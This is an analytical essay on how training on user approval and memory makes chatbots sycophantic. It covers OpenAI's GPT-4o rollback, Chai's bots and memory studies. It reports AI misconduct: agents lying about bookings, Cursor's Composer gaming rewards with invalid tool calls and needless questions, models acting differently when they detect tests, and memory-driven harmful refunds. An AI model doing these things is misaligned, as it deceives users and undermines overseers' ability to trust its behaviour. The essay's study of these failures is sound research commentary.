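People were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, but they rated the deceptive one 0.05 points higher, so a company that looked only at those immediate ratings would have released it. Training on hindsight also carried over to other subjects to some extent. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher scores are better, the original model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the hindsight version 0.50.

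This is the most promising remedy among these experiments, but it was tested under favorable conditions. Whether a television has 8K is a single fact that the buyer can check at once. The human participants also chose from a short list of questions and got replies written in advance. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. A simulator could easily show the café owner her first payday with no money set aside for wages, but it would have much more trouble predicting whether she'd be happier if she had never opened it.

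Hindsight would probably have stopped the lie in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, since the traveller would have discovered at the airport that there was no reservation. It might not have stopped the chatbot from talking people out of the trip, because someone who stays at home doesn't learn what the trip would have been like. Participants in the shopping study who bought nothing also received no further information. For hindsight to work here, the simulator would also have to show people the option they turned down.

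### What simulated users can show

In a simulation, researchers know whether a booking succeeded and exactly how many users are gameable, and they can restart the same kind of agent with a different judge. All of this is hard with the public. Because the users were simulated, no real person lost money or relapsed in these experiments. Kongsilp's 127 runs, each simulating a life of up to a year, took about 1,300 hours of computing in total, or less than two months.

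Simulation is therefore good for showing what a training method does with a particular kind of reaction, but it can't show how common that reaction is. Kongsilp decided how often the shoppers would be polite about a failure, and Williams and colleagues decided that users who took up smoking would enjoy it. The optimistic experiments have the same weakness, since Jin and colleagues decided that their users would never be mistaken about an error in a calculation. Changing these choices could turn an improvement into a decline.

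Simulated users also don't experience what happens after the conversation. A real traveller with a false confirmation will complain, ask for a refund and perhaps stop using the chatbot, and any of these could correct the next version. Williams and colleagues' booking conversations ended before that could happen, which probably made lying look more successful than it would be in practice. Later feedback would do less to correct flattery or a discouraging remark about New York, because the user may never have a reason to complain.

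Real users rarely press rating buttons, and language models are particularly poor at imitating this behavior. Williams and colleagues found that models were very bad at following instructions to give such occasional feedback, so the researchers converted scores from 1 to 10 into thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Their experiment therefore doesn't capture which users choose to rate a conversation, which could determine whether a gameable 2% of users supplies 2% of the ratings or 20%.

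The human tests by El and Zou and by Liang and colleagues fill only part of this gap. Real people reacted to the finished models roughly as simulated users had, but the training feedback in both studies still came from language models. Some of the missing numbers would be fairly easy to collect. For example, a travel company with a booking chatbot could compare its customers' messages with its reservation records and count how often people give thanks for a booking that doesn't exist. It wouldn't have to train a model on this data.

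## Company reports of training on live users

Companies that run chatbots can study real users instead of simulating them. They can give two versions of a system to thousands of people and count how many complain and how many come back. Only a few companies have published results, and they mostly measured whether people kept using the system or approved of it.

### Chai's companion bots

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its customers' behaviour to make the bots more engaging. The bots ran on a language model fine-tuned on novels. It wrote four replies to each message, and a smaller model picked the one users seemed most likely to respond well to. The language model's weights stayed the same,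 though the team hoped to retrain it on new conversations later.

The smaller model had learned from users' past behaviour. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking. In another, it counted as good if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. A third version required both. The team gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group whose bots had no such selection:

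| What counted as a good reply | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user kept talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user didn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting only for continued conversation produced the longest chats but the smallest gain in returning users. The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points, so this result is probably not due to chance. People were apparently more likely to return to bots that avoided the kinds of reply users had rejected. This is mildly encouraging, because asking for a different reply is a judgement about the reply, whereas people can continue a conversation out of habit.

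Still, people also return to habits they would like to break, and the team didn't ask users whether they were glad to have spent the time. Its scoring could also penalize good advice. If a user says they can't cope and the bot persuades them to phone their sister, the conversation ends and the bot's last reply counts as a failure.

Chai collected star ratings, but 84% of rated replies got the maximum of four stars. Selecting replies likely to get four stars made no clear difference to conversation length.

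Irvine and colleagues give only relative changes in retention. A 30% rise could mean that 13 users in 100 stayed instead of 10, or 39 instead of 30. The paper also looks unfinished, with the letter X in place of several numbers. But it has comparison groups and margins of error, which is more than most companies have published since.

Scoring replies by whether the user keeps talking could also make a companion app harder to leave. Suppose a user types "goodnight" and the bot answers, "You're going already?" If the user feels guilty and stays another ten minutes, the reply counts as a success, even though the user wanted to go to bed.

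OpenAI saw the attraction of such apps early because one of them, Replika, ran on its technology. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that the harm some users later suffered from chatbots trained to keep them coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

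### GPT-4o in April 2025

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, its general assistant. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. A spokesperson told the Times that people return because ChatGPT is useful to them.

That April, OpenAI made several changes at once to the training of GPT-4o, trying to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

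OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gave each signal, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer about the café budget scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings make up a quarter of the total score, the frank answer wins by 0.70 to 0.675, but if they make up a third, it loses by 0.67 to 0.70.

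Separate changes can also add up. Another change that gave the flattering answer an extra 0.03 would do no harm by itself, but that answer would win if thumbs ratings already made up a quarter of the score. OpenAI suspects something like this happened, because each of its changes had looked beneficial separately.

The company had several chances to notice the sycophancy. Results from its automatic tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, so they were unlikely to detect the model flattering an ordinary user who asked for an opinion on a business plan.

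OpenAI also gave a few candidate versions to small groups of users. Four employees told the Times that the clear favourite was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

The only warning before the launch came from employees who chatted with the model to see how it felt. OpenAI says that some of them found its behaviour "slightly off", but that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Sources told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a discussion channel about its sycophancy. The accounts could both be accurate if the discussion never became a formal objection, but in the Times's version the company had a much clearer warning.

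OpenAI launched HH anyway, because the users who tried it had liked it. The release finished on Friday, 25 April, and complaints started right away. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the instructions it gives the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began returning to an earlier version.

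Users' approval had helped to cause the fault twice, first as a reward in training and then in the comparison used to pick HH. Removing the thumbs ratings from training would have removed only the first influence. The second resembles the outer loop that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied, in which someone repeatedly keeps the best performer. Picking one version out of a handful gives a model far less information about users than training does, but here it determined which version hundreds of millions of people got.

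Users' complaints then exposed within a weekend what the company's tests had missed. Someone who presses thumbs-up is usually alone, reading an answer about their own idea, whereas the people who complained could see each other's screenshots, and some were testing ChatGPT with ideas they knew were terrible. Flattery is much easier to recognize when it praises an idea you know is bad than when it praises a plan you're serious about.

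### After the rollback

The earlier version, known internally as GG, had come out in late March. OpenAI described its behaviour as "more balanced", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. The Times reports that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. So public complaints led OpenAI to remove the most obvious flattery, but a milder form remained.

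The milder form may have mattered more. In March, before HH existed, Altman and others had received a stream of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. These people weren't complaining, so thumbs-down ratings would not have identified them. The Times later identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often such crises happen, or whether training on feedback caused any of them.

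OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Many people have these illnesses without ever talking to a chatbot, so the figure is weak evidence of what ChatGPT caused. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but loneliness could as easily be a cause of heavy use as a result of it. The result is still a good reason not to treat daily use as a sign that people are doing well.

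In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when collecting and using feedback. It also raised the idea of democratic input into ChatGPT's default behavior. Its longer account, about three days later, focused on the release process. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some versions early, and hold back a model for problems such as deception or a bad personality even if users liked it in tests. It would also announce small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected it to be subtle.

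The second set of promises is easier to keep because a company can run a sycophancy test immediately, while measuring long-term satisfaction requires defining it and then waiting for results. If long-term satisfaction means that people are still using ChatGPT after six months, Chai had already measured something similar. The experts Fortune (2025) consulted doubted that there was an easy fix and thought that fully dealing with sycophancy would require substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

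The accounts also leave unclear how much earlier versions had learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The first says OpenAI generally uses such signals to teach its models, while the second describes the April signal as an addition. Outsiders therefore can't compare a GPT-4o that learned from users' ratings with one that didn't, which would best show what the ratings did.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

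In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusions more. Stanford psychiatrists who tested both models with Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. Many users hated GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints that filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost at once. Some came from people whose way of working had depended on an older model, and others from people who felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

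In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February. A campaign called #keep4o (2026) accused OpenAI of "the unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". TechRadar's *'I'm grieving': OpenAI has switched off ChatGPT-4o* (2026) reported that a petition had almost 21,000 signatures. Some users tried to build their own copies of the model, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One woman told the BBC that the "death" of her AI husband, Barry, had left her in tears.

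OpenAI justified the decision by pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. More people than that probably wanted it, since the company had restored it only for subscribers. Small (2026) mentions another consideration, that several wrongful death lawsuits named the model.

It's hard to say whether these users wanted something against their own considered judgement. They had thought about it for months, some had used both models every day, and they had organized. That is much more reflection than a thumbs-up involves. But many of them had also been getting flattering replies from GPT-4o during those months, and reflection may strengthen a person's attachment to a flattering model if they talk the matter over with it. Carroll and Foote's problem of influenceable preferences therefore applies to anyone who asked GPT-4o whether to sign the petition.

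The campaign also mixed up several wishes. Someone can want a warm manner, or help with fiction, without wanting a chatbot to approve of bad plans. OpenAI tried to separate these wishes. OpenAI (2026) says that users' feedback about warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people can now choose a friendlier tone and adjust how enthusiastic ChatGPT is. This is another way for users to change a model after release. Employees read the feedback and decide how to respond, which leaves room for judgement, but commercial pressure can still influence the decision. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to goals that included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

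OpenAI hasn't shown whether it restored the warmth without the flattery. A company could test this fairly easily by asking about the same bad business ideas with the chatbot set to each available tone, and counting how often its answers identify the main flaw.

### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor's programming model, Composer, gets feedback from people who will soon find out whether its work is good. The company turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that in a comparison with real users, this training made Composer 1.5's edits stay in the code 2.28% more often and led users to send 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

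Small gains like these could add up quickly at several updates a day. But the team doesn't give the group sizes, the margins of error or the starting rates. The new version also responded 10.3% faster. Chai found that adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so some of Cursor's users may have been less dissatisfied simply because they had waited less.

Frequent updates also have a technical advantage. Training a model on reactions to an older version may correct habits the model no longer has, or keep pushing a change after it has stopped helping. With a five-hour cycle, nearly all the reactions are to the version being trained, unlike in the WildChat experiments.

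Composer also learned to cheat. When it needs to read a file or run a command, it writes an instruction called a tool call. Cursor originally threw out every training example in which a tool call was invalid. Composer then learned to write invalid tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, and so avoided a bad score.

Cursor threw out examples with broken calls, so the model was never rewarded for making them. The habit spread because every valid attempt at a hard task risked a bad score, and bad scores made valid attempts less likely. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, broken calls became more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

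The second trick is harder to tell from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 point if they reject it, while a question earns nothing. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept is then worth −0.2 points on average, so Composer does better by asking. Often the user would also prefer the question. But if questions are never penalised, the model can keep asking even after the user has made everything clear. The share of Composer's replies that contained edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

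Most of Composer's training doesn't involve customers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later version, built by training Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on a large amount of code and on simulated programming sessions. A scoring system rewarded correct and concise code and added points or penalties for style and communication. Live feedback therefore refines a model that can already program, which partly explains the small percentages.

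### Cheating that users can and cannot see

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more incentive to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark. When users complain about an attempt to cheat, their complaints in effect serve as bug reports.

Cursor's two examples don't support this very well, because both tricks kept users' judgments from counting. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor had discarded those examples, and when the model asked a question instead of editing, users had no edit to reject. The company caught the second trick by monitoring how often the model edited code, but doesn't explain how it found the first. Monitoring also works in simulations. While training Composer 2 in simulation, the team noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code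 comments, or to do everything through the terminal, and added rewards to discourage this.

The team also reasons that if the reward "truly captures what users want", a higher reward means a better model by definition. That's correct, but the difficulty is in knowing whether the reward does capture what users want.

The argument is strongest where mistakes soon cause users trouble. If Composer breaks the login page, someone will find out when they try to log in. Code edits get tested sooner than almost any other advice. Most of Cursor's users react within an hour of an edit, and by then they may have run the program several times.

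Even in programming, users miss some mistakes. An edit with a security hole may stay in the code for years because nobody noticed the hole, and it would be counted as a success in training. The same goes for code that hides an error message without fixing the error. If users sometimes rejected honest fixes but nearly always kept code that concealed the problem, training on this measure would favour concealment. Cursor also runs each version of Composer through standard tests before release, which should catch some of these faults, but only those that someone thought to test for.

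In other fields, the user may learn only much later whether the chatbot was right, like the café owner on her first payday, or may never learn. A patient whose stomach ache goes away can't tell whether the chatbot was right or lucky. Retraining every five hours wouldn't help either of them, because their feedback doesn't contain that information.

Cursor expects user feedback to become rarer but clearer as its agents take on longer jobs, because a user who returns after several hours will judge a finished piece of work. I think the feedback could become either clearer or less clear. A finished program is easier to try out than a single edit, but it is also much longer, and few people will read all of it.

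The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. A model that learned from one firm's programmers would pick up how they like to name things and lay out their code, which is harmless and useful assimilation. But if those programmers never wrote tests, the model would probably learn not to write them either.

### User feedback in 2026

OpenAI uses complaints to test its models, which is more careful than turning them directly into rewards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on a model released in September, describes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI gives the new model the same conversations and checks whether it repeats that error or makes any other. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol.

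This lets users point out where a model fails without letting them decide what the right answer is. Someone who flags a correct statement about antibiotics won't teach the model anything false, as long as whoever checks the answers does it properly. But the test contains only errors that somebody noticed, so a model could get steadily better on it while keeping every mistake that its users believed.

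The card also reports tests for emotional reliance, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model and try to draw it into unhealthy behaviour. Astra again did better than its predecessor. None of the headings in the chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment is about sycophancy, though OpenAI promised in 2025 to test for it before each launch. OpenAI may still run such tests without publishing the results, but outsiders can't tell from the card whether flattery has gone up or down.

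On sycophancy, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, meaning ones that spoil the user's enthusiasm. A developer who trains against flattery apparently has to watch for the opposite fault. The café owner should hear about wages, but the model needn't remind her, every time she mentions a new kind of bun, that most cafés fail.

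Good results on such tests may not carry over to ordinary conversations. In its latest audit, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of test conversations, and Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company says little about how this changed the model's behaviour. A model that recognizes a test might flatter less in it than it does with a real customer, so the test would understate how much the model flatters customers.

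To learn about users' considered judgement, a company would have to ask them some months later whether the chatbot's advice had turned out well, and compare their answers with those of people whose chatbot had not learned from users' reactions. This comparison matters most for assimilation and corruption, and none of these companies has published it. OpenAI gave no figures from its tests of HH. Chai and Cursor compared groups of users, but counted what they did over hours or weeks. OpenAI could have made the comparison in 2025 with the users it was already dividing into groups.

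A company that relies less on users' approval has to score answers some other way, which has its own risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly and surprisingly bad at working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also reports that most user reactions were negative. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model, but the company seems to have heard similar complaints. Altman acknowledged that there was more work to do to make the models "nice to work with", and promised to prioritize it in the next releases.

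## Memory, user profiles and long conversations

People can also change how a chatbot answers without anyone retraining it. Notes about a user, or hours of earlier conversation, become part of the text the model responds to. In many tests, this added text makes the model agree with the user more.

### From a conversation to a note

Suppose the café owner mentions that she is proud of her budget and that her sister is always negative about money. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical memory system carries this into later chats. The system extracts short notes from the conversation, such as "User is opening a café" and "User finds her sister negative about money". When she starts a new chat, it retrieves the notes that seem relevant and inserts them, often as a bulleted list, into the text that the model reads along with her message.

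The best-known chatbots seem to use a simpler method, usually putting a fixed set of notes at the start of every conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases this description on instructions that people have extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If the café owner asks about a rash, the model is also given the notes about her sister.

Since the weights stay the same, the line about the sister changes only the answers the café owner gets. But if a company gives an agent one set of notes for all its customers, what the agent learns from one customer affects how it treats the next.

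### A paragraph about the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose analysis of three groups of raters appeared earlier, also measured how a user profile affects inappropriate agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages for made-up people, with each message designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. Fourteen models answered the messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person placed just before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

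A profile of the wrong person made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so the models weren't just reacting to having more text. But long conversations about someone's life raised the rate by about 2 points, even when that person wasn't the user. Perhaps personal talk makes a model more sociable in general.

The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. When that conversation was technical, the rate was only 2.42 points higher than with no added text. An assistant that reads its notes at the start of a chat may therefore be most likely to agree in the first few messages.

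These users were fictional, and the researchers describe the experiment as a stress test. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real people. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice, as if each student were asking, on ten quarrels from r/AmITheAsshole in which Reddit users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

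The models answered with no background, with the student's whole conversation history, or with a memory profile that software had distilled from it. The last two columns show the change in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
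| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The text introducing the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. Consistent with this, how accurately a model could describe the student's personality made no clear difference.

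Some models became more sycophantic even after long conversations that contained nothing about the student, by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. This conflicts with the Meta result for technical text, although the two studies used different filler and different questions. It is still unclear how much conversation length alone affects sycophancy.

On politics, by contrast, the conversation history brought a model's explanations of policy closer to the students' own views only if the model could work out those views. When it worked them out very accurately, the students' ratings of how well the explanations reflected their views rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

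The study was small, the quarrels weren't the students' own, and the researchers built their own memory system because they couldn't test commercial ones. But GPT 5.1's results suggest that a model can be given a lot of information about someone without becoming more flattering.

### What the notes leave out

Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer tried to find out why a short set of notes would do more harm than the full conversation. They generated conversations in which a user defended a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a question that the belief would lead it to answer wrongly, and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any background switched to the user's wrong answer.

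When GPT-5.2 was given the whole conversation, it changed its answer to 5.7% of the moral questions. When it was given notes from one of three commercial memory systems instead, the rate was 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2%, depending on the system. On science and medicine questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, perhaps because GPT-5.2 was more confident in those answers.

Much of the damage came from the systems' notes, which recorded what the user believed and often dropped the assistant's objection. Suppose the assistant tells the café owner that wages are missing, and she snaps that she'll manage. The note might say "User believes she can manage without staff" and leave out the missing wages, so the assistant would start the next conversation from her belief.

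How the software introduced the text also mattered. When the researchers showed a model the full conversation on a moral question with minimal framing, it switched 12.6% of the time. When they presented the same conversation as memories, it switched 21.4% of the time. Extracted notes produced higher rates, 27.7% with minimal framing and 31.2% when presented as memories.

Memory of this kind passes on what the user believed, whether or not it was true. If the user in the original conversation admitted the mistake, the rate for Mem0, the worst of the three systems, fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When the user had been right, notes from two of the systems led models to correct their answers to about 87% of the moral questions they had first got wrong, though there were few such questions.

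Better note-taking removed much of the problem. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of similar length that covered both sides of the conversation. The rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of remembering facts. They don't recommend the method for real products yet, because it can't reconcile a new summary with an old one that contradicts it.

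### Opinions that shift during a conversation

A conversation can change a model's answers even when the model keeps no notes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests. Each model then debated the question for ten rounds with another model that took the opposite side, and answered it again. GPT-5's stated position changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%.

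The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position, and both models changed their choices in about 40% of cases. In a related test, where one model tried to persuade the other, stated opinions changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

Reading had a smaller effect. The models read up to 80,000 words by or about political thinkers and figures, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed the most, shifting its position on 27.2% of the questions. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to a question, the change didn't consistently shrink, so the models seem to have picked up a general outlook from the text as well as responding to particular arguments.

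A change of opinion can be an improvement rather than corruption, since a good argument should sometimes change someone's mind. Claude often argued for refusing a request in these debates, so a model that gave way to Claude may have become more careful. The experiment doesn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse.

The study also had no human participants, and a model that argues a case for ten rounds is probably more fluent and patient than most users. The researchers asked their questions immediately afterwards, so they don't know how long the changes would last.

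### Remembering what earned a high rating

An agent's memory can also include how people rated its past actions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how reading such a record affects what a model does next. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request.

In more than 60% of the cases, leading models with memories did what had received good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business using them. Without the memories, none did this in any case. When one request came from a person who had been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro, guided by its memories, reassured them and suggested deep breathing.

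The researchers also simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its rate of unsafe answers jumped. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund in the previous ten rounds and received a high rating. After that it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

The rating accurately reflected how the customer felt, but not the refund's cost to the company. Retraining would normally have averaged that rating with thousands of others, but an agent that consults its memory can act on a single striking example. The service agent only repeated what had worked, which is much cruder than Herd's argument that an agent might reason from its memories to new aims.

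Shao and colleagues told the models to treat memories as reference material and decide independently, which reduced the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. The histories were written to create a conflict between past ratings and good service, so neither figure estimates how often real agents make harmful choices. The feedback came from the researchers or from simulated customers.

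Another of their experiments, often quoted alongside these, involved no human feedback. A coding agent wrote down strategies that had worked on programming problems and read them before later tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

The same goes for *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). In its main experiment with a single agent, a program gave points for correct answers to maths problems and deducted more points for using a coding tool than for working without one. The agents first solved easy problems, on which the tool usually wasn't worth the deduction. With each round added to their memory, they used the tool less on hard problems that needed it. One model trained specifically to use the tool went from using it on 57.3% of hard problems to 17.2% over five rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

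Both experiments show that a model's memory of what succeeded can override a trained habit without any change to its weights. No person approved or disapproved of anything in either experiment, so they are not evidence about what a model would learn from people's approval.

### Telling a preference from flattery

Most people who use memory want it for good reasons. Someone with a nut allergy shouldn't have to mention it every time they ask for a recipe, and a programmer shouldn't have to keep explaining how the tests work. Memory can also store a person's considered judgement. After losing money on a forgotten cost, the café owner could ask her assistant to check every budget for missing costs, even when it annoys her. On a bad evening, that saved request would be a better guide to what she wants than her reaction to the answer.

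So an assistant that goes along with a user may be doing what it should. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) show how common this is. They had Claude analyse 308,210 of its conversations with users from one week in February 2025, excluding those mainly about facts. Claude labelled the values that users expressed and how it had responded to them.

Claude mostly supported those values and often echoed them, for example by appealing to authenticity when the user did. When people asked about their wellbeing or relationships, it more often acknowledged their concern and suggested another way to see it. It strongly resisted in 3.0% of conversations, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

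We can't tell from these figures how much of the support was flattery. Users most often stated values such as authenticity, efficiency and clarity, which an assistant has little reason to oppose. In 54.9% of the conversations, they didn't state any values. To detect flattery, researchers need to know when Claude should have disagreed.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by using questions for which the proper use of a memory is clear. If a user once said their school taught them that the Great Wall is visible from space, that shouldn't affect the assistant's answer when asked whether it is. If the user likes concise writing, the assistant still shouldn't cut required detail from a team report. When comparing laptops on their specifications, it shouldn't rank the user's favourite above a better one. But if the user asks for a personal recommendation, the assistant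 should use what it knows about their tastes, and if those have changed, it should use the most recent ones.

Telling a model to be careful with memory improves its accuracy on some kinds of questions and reduces it on others. When Xiang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash such an instruction along with the full earlier conversation, its accuracy rose by 31.6 points on questions where memory conflicted with evidence. On questions that called for personalization, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory system.

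Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they filtered the notes. Their software scored how similar each note was to the user's question and left out those below a threshold. The strictest setting, which discarded nearly all the notes, reduced the sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14% but raised the failure rate on questions that required a memory from 20% to 97%.

Those sycophancy rates are high partly because of how the researchers designed the test. They searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a question as failed if any of three answers was sycophantic. If its answers were independent, a model that gave a sycophantic answer 70% of the time would fail about 97% of questions (1 − 0.3³). The median failure rate for the 18 models was also about 97%, but this doesn't measure how often they give sycophantic answers in ordinary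 use.

The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. Across the 18 models, skill at using helpful memories was only weakly related to sycophancy. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both used helpful memories very well, but Gemini failed every sycophancy question and Claude failed 87.5%. GPT-5.2 did best on sycophancy, failing 59%, though it missed more of the helpful memories. The researchers also used software to improve the models' instructions by trial and error. Instructions to judge how relevant each memory was, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts, gave a better balance than an instruction to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary.

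A user can correct an assistant, see the correction in its memory, and still get answers based on the old preference. In the questions about changed preferences, one memory system retrieved both the old preference and the new one almost every time, but Qwen3-8B, the small model that used them, answered correctly only 24% of the time. With another system, it was right 53% of the time when it was given only the new preference and 26% when it was given both. Larger models should do better, and with the first system DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 73% of the time.

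A developer could distinguish respect for a user's preference from flattery by changing the note about that preference and comparing the assistant's answers. For example, the assistant could review the café budget three times, with a note that the owner likes gentle criticism, with a note that she likes bluntness, and with no note. The tone should vary, but all three reviews should mention the missing wages. If the gentle review leaves them out, the assistant is flattering her. If she asks what to cook for dinner, though, the content of the answer should change with her tastes.

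This test requires someone to know which parts of an answer should stay the same. That is easy to judge for wages but not for whether she should open the café, since her savings and appetite for risk are good reasons to advise her differently from somebody else. For questions like that, a company could save a second answer generated without memory, show her both a year later, and ask which she would rather have had.
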